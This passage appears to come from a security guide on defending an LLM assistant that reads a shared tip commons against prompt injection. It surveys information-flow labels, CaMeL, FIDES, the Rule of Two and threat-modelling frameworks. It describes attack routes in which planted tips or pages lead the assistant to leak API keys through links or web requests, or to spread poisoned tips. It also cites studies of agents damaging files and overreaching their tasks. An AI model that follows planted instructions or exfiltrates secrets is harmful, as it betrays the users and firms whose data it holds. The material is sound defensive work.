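A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who could have influenced it. Both ideas come from military computing in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. Under their rules, a program may not read above its user's clearance, and a program working at one level may not write to a lower one. The second rule matters more here because it stops a program that has secrets open from copying them into a public file, even if someone has tampered with the program.

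Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect data from corruption. In one version of his model, a program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and the program can no longer write to anything above that level.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both kinds of label to LLM assistants. Let $W(x)$ be the people who could have written $x$ and $R(x)$ the people who may read it. Anything $z$ derived from $x$ and $y$ then has the labels

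$$W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. An error in the summary could have come from anyone who wrote to either file. In the simplest version, each file is labelled as secret or not secret, and as trusted or untrusted. The summary is secret if either file was secret, and untrusted if either was untrusted. The rule is pessimistic because any part of a context window can influence any part of the output.

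The software then needs a policy for each tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two tests. For a context $c$, a set of trusted people $\mathcal{T}$ and an exit $e$ that the people in $A(e)$ can observe, the tests are

$$\text{trusted action: } W(c) \subseteq \mathcal{T} \qquad\qquad \text{permitted flow: } A(e) \subseteq R(c)$$

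A tool call with consequences, such as changing a record, is allowed only if nobody but trusted people has influenced the context. A call that sends data out is allowed if it meets that condition or if every recipient is permitted to read the data. In the first case the user presumably meant to send the data, and in the second nothing leaks. This rule stops secret data from being sent out under the influence of untrusted text, as in Willison's lethal trifecta.

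### What the rule closes on the example assistant

Suppose the developer asks about the failed deployment, and the assistant opens the configuration file (S2) and then a stranger's tip (S4). Costa and colleagues treat the user's prompt as trusted and public by default, which is reasonable unless the developer pastes a key into it.

| In the context window | Who could have influenced it | Who may read all of it |
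|---|---|---|
| S1 | The developer | Everyone |
| S1 and S2 | The developer | The developer |
| S1, S2 and S4 | Anyone with an account | The developer |

In the last row the context is both secret and untrusted, and most of the exits close.

| Exit | Result | Useful work this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| E1, plain text | Open, since only the developer sees it | None |
| E1, links and images | Closed | Linking to the vendor's instructions |
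| E2 | Closed | Fetching the vendor's status page |
| E3 | Closed | Drafting a tip for others with the same error |
| E4 | Closed | Recording the cause in a ticket |
| E5 | Closed, unless the operators count as permitted readers | Keeping a full log |

The assistant can still explain the failure, but it can't do most of the rest of the job. It can do some of it by changing the order of its steps. If it reads the tip, fetches the status page and then opens the configuration file, it sends the request while its context holds nothing secret. The ticket and the new tip stay blocked because both change a record that other people rely on, and a stranger could have influenced the text.

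The "either test" policy has a gap at E3. When the assistant drafted a tip from Firm A's own notes about its card processor, no stranger had influenced the context, so the draft would have passed the first test and gone to every tenant. Proposals to the commons should have to pass both tests, even though it is inconvenient to block tips based on private notes until a person releases them.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

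An assistant can avoid much of this blocking if the model that chooses its actions never reads the untrusted text. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and puts its results in named slots, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents.

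*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind found in this design. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address. Text planted in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

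DeepMind's own system, CaMeL (2025), adds labels to the two models:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
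4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tags. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it unless it is already on a trusted list.

If the developer at Firm A asked the assistant to copy the best tip about an error into a ticket, a planted instruction could change the ticket's wording but could not add a web request, because the program was complete before the tip was opened.

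These systems are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts where an attacker has planted instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). SecureClaw's own system completed 59, with a low but nonzero attack success rate. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may account for some of the difference. CaMeL's security result looks solid, but how many tasks it completes depends heavily on the set-up.

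Planning in advance also gets harder as tasks get longer. The program may branch on what a tool returns, but the model has to write every branch beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer, where the plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended the design to teams of agents. Protecting each agent separately substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, and tracking data between agents usually caused a smaller further reduction.

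*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the plan before anything runs. It maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. For the example assistant, the rule might be that no path may open S2 and then reach E3. CaMeL would detect the violation only at the last step, after running all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and returns the path to the model, which tries to write a better plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

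### FIDES: hide the text that would lower trust

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the model plan as it goes. When the retriever returns a tip, FIDES works as follows:

1. Each field of the result arrives with its own labels. The tip's text is untrusted, but the date that the commons recorded for it can be trusted.
2. If a field would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
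3. The model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the labels.
4. If the model can't choose its next step without knowing the contents, it can open the variable. The context is then untrusted from that point on.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before every tool call.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, or to a choice from a short list. A yes or no answer to "Does this tip concern certificates?" gives the tip's author at most one bit of influence, which a policy may accept. Costa and colleagues did not test this option because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

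Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With checks, none succeeded against either, so the reason to prefer FIDES is that it completes more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
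|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Never opens a variable, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Better models reduce this loss of 34 percentage points because they make fewer mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

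The perfect security score is also partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work, but a designer at a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are also unfair to labels because many commercial agents already ask the user to approve each consequential action, and so complete few tasks alone. The researchers measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using o3-mini could complete without asking the user. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1% because it gives the model the labels and policies to plan around.

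WASP is a benchmark in which a browser agent upvotes or comments on posts. Its attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which never needed to ask for approval. These tasks suit the design unusually well, because the agent can upvote a post without reading it.

Other recent systems track influence more finely. Agent-Sentry, described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), checks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive inputs. Commercial products lag behind this research. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they mostly rely on the user or a second LLM to approve actions.

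### Separate sessions for private and shared material

A simpler way to keep untrusted content away from private data is to handle them in separate sessions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", where the agent browses without the user's credentials. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, calls this very smart and does much the same with programming agents. An injected instruction can still misdirect such an agent, but the agent has no logged-in account to misuse.

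The example assistant could use a public session that has web access and reads S4 and S5, and a private session that reads S2 and S3. Passing results between them is difficult. The public session's summary of the tip is still a stranger's text, so the private session becomes both secret and untrusted as soon as it reads the summary. It can use the summary to answer the developer in plain text, but its other exits have to stay closed. Passing material from the private session to the public one would put Firm A's data in a session with web access.

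The agent in the table that never opens a variable is the closest thing to a benchmark result for strict separation. No genuine attack succeeded against it, even without policy checks. With policy checks, it completed 46% of tasks, though Costa and colleagues warn that some of those successes were guesses, or tasks where doing nothing happened to be right. Separation also has to cover storage, so a ticket that the public session writes must keep its untrusted label when the private session retrieves it.

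### The Rule of Two

Small teams may not have the time to label every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole sessions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
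- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should start a new session with a fresh context window, or have a person or another reliable check approve its actions. An agent may also switch during a session, for example by starting with web access and no private data, then permanently giving up communication before it opens internal systems. The same reordering let the example assistant fetch the status page.

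The rule is easy to remember and needs no special software, but it is much cruder than labels. The example assistant has all three properties in almost every useful session, so the rule would require supervision throughout. FIDES, by contrast, would let the assistant copy an unread tip from one place to another.

In a later post, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison wrote that he liked the rule "a lot" because, unlike the trifecta, it covers harmful actions as well as stolen data. On reflection, he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed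 "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the assistant reads only the commons and the web, and proposes tips. Because it has no private data, a designer might label it [A] and [C] and let it run unsupervised. But every tenant's assistant reads the commons, so planted text that spread into new tips could do a lot of harm. The designer has to recognise, without help from the three letters, that the commons is itself a sensitive system.

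### What labels leave to people

If a tip recommends the wrong package, a correctly labelled assistant will still pass the advice on to the developer, because the rules don't restrict plain text sent to the user. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default, and note that planted text can still make a quarantined model return an empty summary. The false passages in PoisonedRAG would have worked in the same way. The assistant could display the label beside the advice to show that a stranger wrote it, but the developer still has to judge whether the advice is right.

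The calculation also relies on data being labelled correctly when it enters. If the designers of the example assistant labelled everything in S2 as the user's own work, a malicious document that someone had shared with the developer would count as trusted, and every check would pass. Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, though people may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier has found no injection in it, but warn against weakening the guarantee this way. An injection that the classifier missed would then be labelled trusted, and the label checks would not stop it.

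Even with correct labels, some information can escape through the assistant's choices. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and makes that many web requests. Each request is harmless, but anyone who can count them learns the number. Costa and colleagues don't claim that FIDES stops this. They consider blocking it completely too restrictive, because the assistant could then, in effect, do nothing outsiders can observe after it reads a secret.

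Somebody also has to make exceptions. Declassification means deciding that more people may read some data, and endorsement means deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted. Firm A declassifies when its reviewer approves a tip based on internal notes. A developer endorses a stranger's list of steps by reading it and telling the assistant to go ahead.

Endorsement can reduce the number of decisions a user has to make. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user can endorse an email containing ten tasks once instead of approving ten actions. They left blanket declassification out of Prudentia because whether to release private data depends on where it is going, so Prudentia prompts the user about each release.

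*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for LLM agents, puts two useful limits on endorsement, the step that marks data as trusted. Endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. If untrusted text led the program to endorse something, the result remains untrusted, which prevents that text from causing its own endorsement.

### Following a fix from the commons

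Suppose the developer asks the assistant to follow the top-rated fix for an error. The fix has three steps: fetch the vendor's page of recommended settings, compare the timeout there with the one in the configuration file, and record the new value in Firm A's deployment notes. It also contains an instruction to send the configuration to a "diagnostic page". The developer has asked the assistant to follow a stranger's instructions, which these designs are meant to prevent.

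With labels alone, the assistant can read the tip, fetch the vendor's page and make the comparison, but it can't update the notes or send the configuration anywhere. CaMeL has to write its plan before it reads the tip, so it can only follow a fix whose general form it guessed in advance. With separate sessions, one session has the vendor's page and the other has the configuration file, so the private session has to make the comparison and then stop.

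FIDES could have the quarantined model choose each step from a list of options, such as fetching the vendor's page, comparing a setting, updating the notes or stopping. With four options, the tip's author gets at most two bits of influence per choice. This would work for common repairs, but the list wouldn't include unusual fixes, which are a large part of what people want from a commons.

AgentDojo contains the same problem. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. They are right to, because only the user knows whether the instructions in a file are ones they want followed or ones an attacker does, and no label can distinguish the two.

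The developer could therefore endorse the tip, but that would also endorse the sentence they skimmed over. Once the tip counts as trusted, the context passes the trusted-action test. Under a policy that accepts either test, the assistant could then send the configuration to the diagnostic page, because the system would treat this as the developer's intent.

Two changes make this much safer. First, the assistant can ask the developer to endorse only the three steps, written out in plain text, and leave the rest of the tip untrusted. Second, any request that follows an endorsement should pass both tests, so that accepting a stranger's method never also releases Firm A's secrets. The fetch should still come before the assistant opens the configuration file, or the second test will block the fetch too. The note about the new timeout should keep a label naming the tip as its source.

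### Approval fatigue

All of these designs leave the cases they can't settle to the user, and the Anthropic study described earlier showed how unreliable a user's approval can be. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when rushed. Even people who know the risks can make mistakes when they are tired. Willison points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

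Tired users may also switch the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had blanket approval, which some users gave because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do.

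*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants who wrote policies in advance had weaker protection than those who decided as requests came up, even though writing rules in advance lets people think without interruption. Of the 148 actions in the policy group that went beyond the task, 133 went ahead because the user approved them at the time. Many participants had chosen "ask me" as their rule, which postponed the decision until they were busy with something else.

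Asking the user for approval less often helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, cut its approval requests by 84%. Labels have a similar effect, because the system asks only when a check fails. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed and FIDES about 37, with similar completion rates. These counts assume that the user answers every request correctly, so they measure how often the assistant interrupts, not how safe the answers are.

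The content of the request matters too, because the information a user needs may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. "Write timeout = 15 to the deployment notes" looks harmless, and most developers would approve it immediately. They would pay more attention if the request also showed that the number came from a tip by someone outside Firm A. The label already records that fact, and the tip's author can't change the label.

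## Published frameworks applied to the example assistant

Several organisations publish lists and methods for finding threats to AI systems. A designer who has already drawn the boundaries and listed the paths can use them to look for gaps, although each framework has a different purpose and tends to turn up different threats. Three flows in the example assistant bring out the differences:

- The stolen key (S4 to S2 to E1): the assistant reads a planted tip and a configuration file, and its answer contains a link that carries the API key to the tip's author.
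- The published lesson (S2 to E3): nobody attacks, but the assistant drafts a tip from a private file, and the tip reveals something about Firm A.
- The stored tip (S4 to E4): the assistant copies a planted tip into a ticket, where colleagues' assistants will later retrieve it.

### What the frameworks look at

| Framework | What the analyst goes through | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each element of a data-flow diagram, with six kinds of threat | Finding threats in any software |
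| PHANTOM-B | Each LLM in the diagram, with eight prompts | Finding threats that come with calling an LLM |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten ranked risks | Awareness and priorities, where the model is a component |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten risks | The same, where the model acts through tools |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Questions about how the system works | Selecting the threats and controls that apply |
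| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use | Describing and rehearsing attacks |
| SLOT | Stages of a RAG pipeline | Comparing attacks on RAG with defences |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Types of attack on machine learning | A common vocabulary |
| MAESTRO | Layers of an agent system | Threat modelling for agents |

Analysts often apply STRIDE to one element of a diagram at a time. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) does this for an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The diagram has 5 outside entities, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores. Two STRIDE categories apply to each entity, three to each flow, six to each process and four to each store, so a complete analysis covers 5 × 2 + 33 × 3 + 7 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 167 cases.

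How an analyst draws the model affects which threats they find. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run their model on their own servers, so they drew it as a process and recorded indirect prompt injection as tampering with that process. They say they would have drawn a model reached through a provider's API as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as its main threats. The example assistant could easily use a model this way, and an analyst who followed the same rule would then have no model process under which to record indirect injection. It's safer to draw the step that assembles the context window as a separate process, because the application's own software performs that step no matter who runs the model.

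Shostack designed PHANTOM-B, released in July 2026, for developers who call an LLM rather than train one. Its letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. It covers only the parts of the diagram around the LLM, so a team still needs STRIDE or something similar for the rest. It leaves out controls because Shostack thinks they change faster than the threats do.

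The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes one top-ten list for LLM applications and another for agentic applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the LLM list on 3 August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, the LLM list covers models used as components, while the agentic list covers models that act and have tools and memory. The example assistant explains errors and also writes tickets, so its designers need both lists.

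Prompt injection is first on the LLM list. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in how an application stores and searches embeddings, are ninth. Many of these flaws involve no planted instruction, as when a shared index returns another tenant's notes. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the entry from the previous edition, recommends permission checks in the index and unalterable retrieval logs. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which would exclude most contributors to the example assistant's commons.

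OWASP's AI Exchange, a 300-page guide, is meant to be comprehensive. In OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, designers answer questions about their system to identify which threats apply. Nine of the questions concern RAG, including one that designers could easily overlook: what the system does when a permission check fails. If the system continues without the check, an attacker can bypass the check by making it fail.

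MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques, grouped by the attacker's goal. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that ATLAS had 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 the month before, and that MITRE added more for agents in February 2026. The security company Zenity contributed 14 of the agent entries, including one on poisoning an agent's context.

SLOT, the framework used in Xu and colleagues' survey of RAG security, records where in the pipeline an attack acts, which layer of defence corresponds to that point, and which security property the attack violates.

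NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards agency, defines standard names for attacks on machine learning. Vectra AI lists its main categories as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. It helps a team write a register that others will understand, but it isn't a method for working through a diagram. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers. A team would first have to assign each source and exit to a layer, and the result for a single flow would depend on those choices. Shostack rates MAESTRO very hard to learn because it doesn't follow the four questions, though he was comparing it with his own method and hadn't evaluated how detailed it is.

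### The three flows compared

The other seven frameworks can be compared directly. "Named" means the framework describes the threat closely enough for an analyst to write it down. "Implied" means a category covers the threat, but the analyst has to work out the mechanism.

| Framework | Stolen key | Published lesson | Stored tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Implied: tampering, then information disclosure | Implied: information disclosure | Implied: tampering |
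| PHANTOM-B | Implied: covers injection, but not the link | Implied: a question about where data can go | Implied: prompt injection |
| OWASP LLM list | Named: entries 1, 2 and 10 | Named: entry 2 | Named: entry 1 |
| OWASP agentic list | Named: entry 1 | Implied: entry 2 | Named: entry 6 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Named: the lethal trifecta, with a link as the exit | Implied: disclosure in output | Named: stored injection |
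| MITRE ATLAS | Named: prompt injection and data leakage | Missed | Named: context poisoning |
| SLOT | Implied: covers the planted text, but not the link | Missed | Named: knowledge poisoning |

The newer lists cover the stolen key well, partly because they draw on the same incidents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses EchoLeak as its example of a hijacked goal. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list's last entry, improper output handling, now includes chat windows that automatically load images or other outside resources.

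The AI Exchange gives the example of a team that can leave prompt injection untreated because its only worry is leaked data and its system has no way to send data to an attacker, such as email. The reasoning is correct, but a designer whose assistant can't send email might wrongly rule out the stolen key as a threat, overlooking the links and images that the guide warns about later. The guide therefore works best after the designer has listed every way data can leave the system.

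The published lesson is the hardest threat to find because it has no attacker. ATLAS and SLOT both start from what attackers do. STRIDE covers it under information disclosure, but Nagaraja and Bahsi's examples of that category on a data flow mostly involve outsiders intercepting traffic. Encrypting E3 wouldn't help Firm A, since the tip would still reach every tenant as intended. The agentic list comes closer with tool misuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as including misuse caused by ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges. The LLM list covers the threat most clearly. Respan's account of its second entry, sensitive information disclosure, includes tool call inputs among the places where data can leak, and a proposal to the commons is a tool call.

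STRIDE's tampering category is a poor guide to the stored tip, because tampering usually means changing data without permission, and the assistant is allowed to write tickets. The healthcare system has a similar store of intermediate results, including material from outside sources. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the tampering threats there to weak access controls, integrity checks and input validation. They also assume that components inside the same boundary trust each other, so an outsider's sentence looks internal once the system has stored it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the agentic list's sixth entry as poisoning of RAG stores and memory with effects across sessions, which fits the stored tip much better.

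None of these frameworks replaces the list of paths, because an analyst can't identify E3 from a risk such as "sensitive information disclosure". For this assistant, it is sensible to list the paths, go through the AI Exchange's RAG questions, and then label each threat with its OWASP entry so that other teams recognise it. The label should include the edition, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use and cost) in 2026.

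### How many threats these methods miss

These publications give a designer little basis for judging how complete an analysis will be. Nagaraja and Bahsi don't measure how many threats they missed, and Shostack gives no such figure for PHANTOM-B. Because of page limits, Nagaraja and Bahsi also published their analysis of only one element of each type, which covers 15 of the 167 cases. They excluded over-reliance and assumed that the model's output was trustworthy, so an attack like PoisonedRAG would largely fall outside their analysis.

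OWASP has some evidence on whether practitioners worry about the right threats. For its 2026 LLM list, it collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents.

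OWASP attributes the low injection count to teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if serious attacks were still rare, as the web scans described earlier suggest, or if victims didn't notice them. The incident data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also record what went wrong across many systems and don't measure what share of one system's threats an analyst would have found.

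Shostack offers only an anecdote about whether LLMs can do threat modelling. A student in one of his courses called an LLM-generated diagram "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had discussed why they mattered. Someone could generate a long list of threats from such a diagram without considering the point where a stranger's text is combined with a private file.

A team can make a rough estimate of its own misses by having two people analyse the same diagram separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

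$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two people find 12 and 10 threats, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, and together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the two people work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. People who learned from the same checklist tend to miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. It would be better for one person to use STRIDE and the other to start from the routes by which data can leave the assistant.

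### The register

A threat register lists each threat and what the team has decided to do about it. The one below covers ten threats to the example assistant, starting with how each would happen.

| Threat | Attacker | Path | Boundary crossed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: key in a link | Commons account holder | S4 and S2 to E1 | Strangers' text and the user's private files | The attacker can use the service that the key opens |
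| R2: key in a web request | Author of a web page | S5 and S2 to E2 | Strangers' text and the user's private files | The same |
| R3: published lesson | None | S2 or S3 to E3 | Firm A and every other tenant | Others learn about a supplier or a weakness |
| R4: stored tip | Commons account holder | S4 to E4, then S3 | Strangers' text and Firm A's records | Colleagues take a stranger's words for an internal note |
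| R5: spreading tip | Commons account holder | S4 to E3, then S4 again | One contributor and all tenants | Planted text multiplies under honest users' names |
| R6: wrong advice | Commons account holder | S4 to E1 | A stranger's claim and the developer's decision | The developer installs a bad package or weakens a setting |
| R7: notes reach another tenant | Firm B, or nobody if it is a bug | Firm A's S3 to Firm B's E1 | Firm A and Firm B | Firm B reads Firm A's notes |
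| R8: outdated permission | Employee who has changed teams | S3 to E1 | One team and the rest of Firm A | The employee reads files they no longer have a right to |
| R9: secrets in logs | Operator of the service, or an intruder | S2 to E5 | Firm A and the service's staff | People outside Firm A can read the key |
| R10: runaway cost | Author of a tip or web page | S4 or S5 to the model | Strangers' text and the service's budget | Slow answers and a large bill |

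Each threat then needs a control and a way to check that the control works.

| Threat | Control | Remaining risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Show no link or image whose address the model wrote after reading S2 and S4 | Plain text can still persuade the developer to paste the key into a website | Put a fake key in S2 and a planted tip in S4, and check that no link or image carries the key |
| R2 | Fetch pages before opening private files, then close E2 | A key that the developer pastes into the prompt is present from the start | Use the same fake key with a planted page, and record every outgoing request |
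| R3 | A reviewer at Firm A approves each tip with the original note beside it | Details that identify the firm only in combination | Put an invented supplier in S3, request a tip, and ask an outsider to identify the firm |
| R4 | Keep the stranger's label on the ticket, and have a person approve the text | Hasty approval, and text that someone copies by hand without its label | Store the tip in one session, retrieve the ticket as a colleague in another, and check the label |
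| R5 | Block automatic proposals after the assistant has read S4 or S5 | A person proposes the text in good faith | Run two test tenants on a copy of the commons, and count drafts that repeat a planted phrase |
| R6 | Show who wrote each tip and what a reviewer checked | The developer trusts the tip anyway | Plant a tip that recommends a harmless test package, and count answers that hide its source |
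| R7 | One index per firm, with the same permission check on search, fetching by ID, exports and caches | Shared internal services that the diagram leaves out | Store marked text as Firm A, and look for it as Firm B by every route |
| R8 | Check current permissions just before the model reads a file, and refuse if the check fails | Copies of the file in old tickets | Withdraw access and ask at once, then repeat with the permission service switched off |
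| R9 | Remove secrets before logging, and display logs as plain text | Secrets in unusual formats | Search the logs for the fake key, and see whether the log page loads a logged image |
| R10 | Limit the spending and steps in each session | The limit also stops some long, honest jobs | Serve the assistant a page that never finishes loading |

Each entry also needs an owner, since Firm A can't implement several of these controls itself. For R7, only the company that runs the service can separate the indexes. Judging what a tip reveals, for R3, requires someone at Firm A. The AI Exchange recommends asking suppliers for evidence that they have addressed their share of the threats. If a supplier won't provide it, Firm A can accept the risk, add its own protection or stop using that supplier.

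The remaining risks also need someone's agreement. R6 will stay on the register for as long as the assistant reads the commons.

### Ranking when nobody knows the probabilities

Teams usually rank risks by estimating each one's likelihood and severity and plotting them on a grid. They often score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. For the example assistant, the likelihood scores would be guesses. Multiplying can also hide important differences, since a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) and an unlikely disaster (1 × 5) both score 5.

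A team can get quite far by comparing what it does know, including who could start an attack and what else would have to happen. It can also grade the evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels for techniques in ATLAS: feasible (it worked in research), demonstrated (it worked in an exercise or on a realistic system) and realized (an attacker used it in a real incident).

| Threat | Who can start it | What else has to happen | Strongest evidence | Harm |
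|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2: key in a web request | Anyone with a website | The assistant fetches the page | Demonstrated, as with Rovo | Stolen key |
| R1: key in a link | Any account holder | The assistant retrieves the tip and the user clicks | Demonstrated, as with Slack AI | Stolen key |
| R6: wrong advice | Any account holder | The assistant retrieves the tip and the user follows it | Feasible, as with PoisonedRAG | Faulty or unsafe software |
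| R3: published lesson | Nobody needs to attack | A reviewer misses it | Similar leaks have happened, as with the screenshots | Exposed supplier or weakness |

If one threat is at least as bad as another in every column and worse in at least one, it should rank higher whatever the probabilities are. R2 ranks above R1 by this rule because it needs no click and is at least as bad in every other column. If Firm A considers a stolen key worse than faulty software, R1 ranks above R6. R3 is easier to trigger than R2 and has stronger evidence, but it probably does less harm, so the rule can't order them. Firm A has to decide how much its secrets matter compared with its keys.

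A threat with no well-known case in the evidence column may not have been investigated, because researchers tend to publish attacks that make good demonstrations.

A team can also work out how likely a threat would have to be to justify a control. If the control costs $c$ a year, the harm would cost $h$, and the control prevents a fraction $r$ of cases, it pays for itself when the yearly probability $p$ is above

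$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{r\,h}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stolen key would cost Firm A £100,000, and that doing without the assistant's own links would waste £1,000 of developers' time a year and prevent nine thefts out of ten. The control is then worth having if the chance of theft without it is above about 1.1% a year. Firm A doesn't need to know whether the real chance is 5% or 50%, because both are above that threshold. The method is less helpful if reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the threshold, but the team then knows which number it needs to find out.

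Some controls deserve priority because they work against several threats. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the register above, the controls for R1, R2, R4 and R5 all depend on identifying the source of each piece of text in the context window. Reliable source labels would therefore be a good control to build first, even if none of those four threats ranked first.

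### Testing with fake secrets and scripted models

The simplest test for leaks uses marker secrets, which are unique random strings that look like real keys. The tester puts a different marker in each private store, so that any leaked marker identifies the store it came from. The tester then runs ordinary jobs with planted tips and pages, and searches everything that leaves the assistant for the markers.

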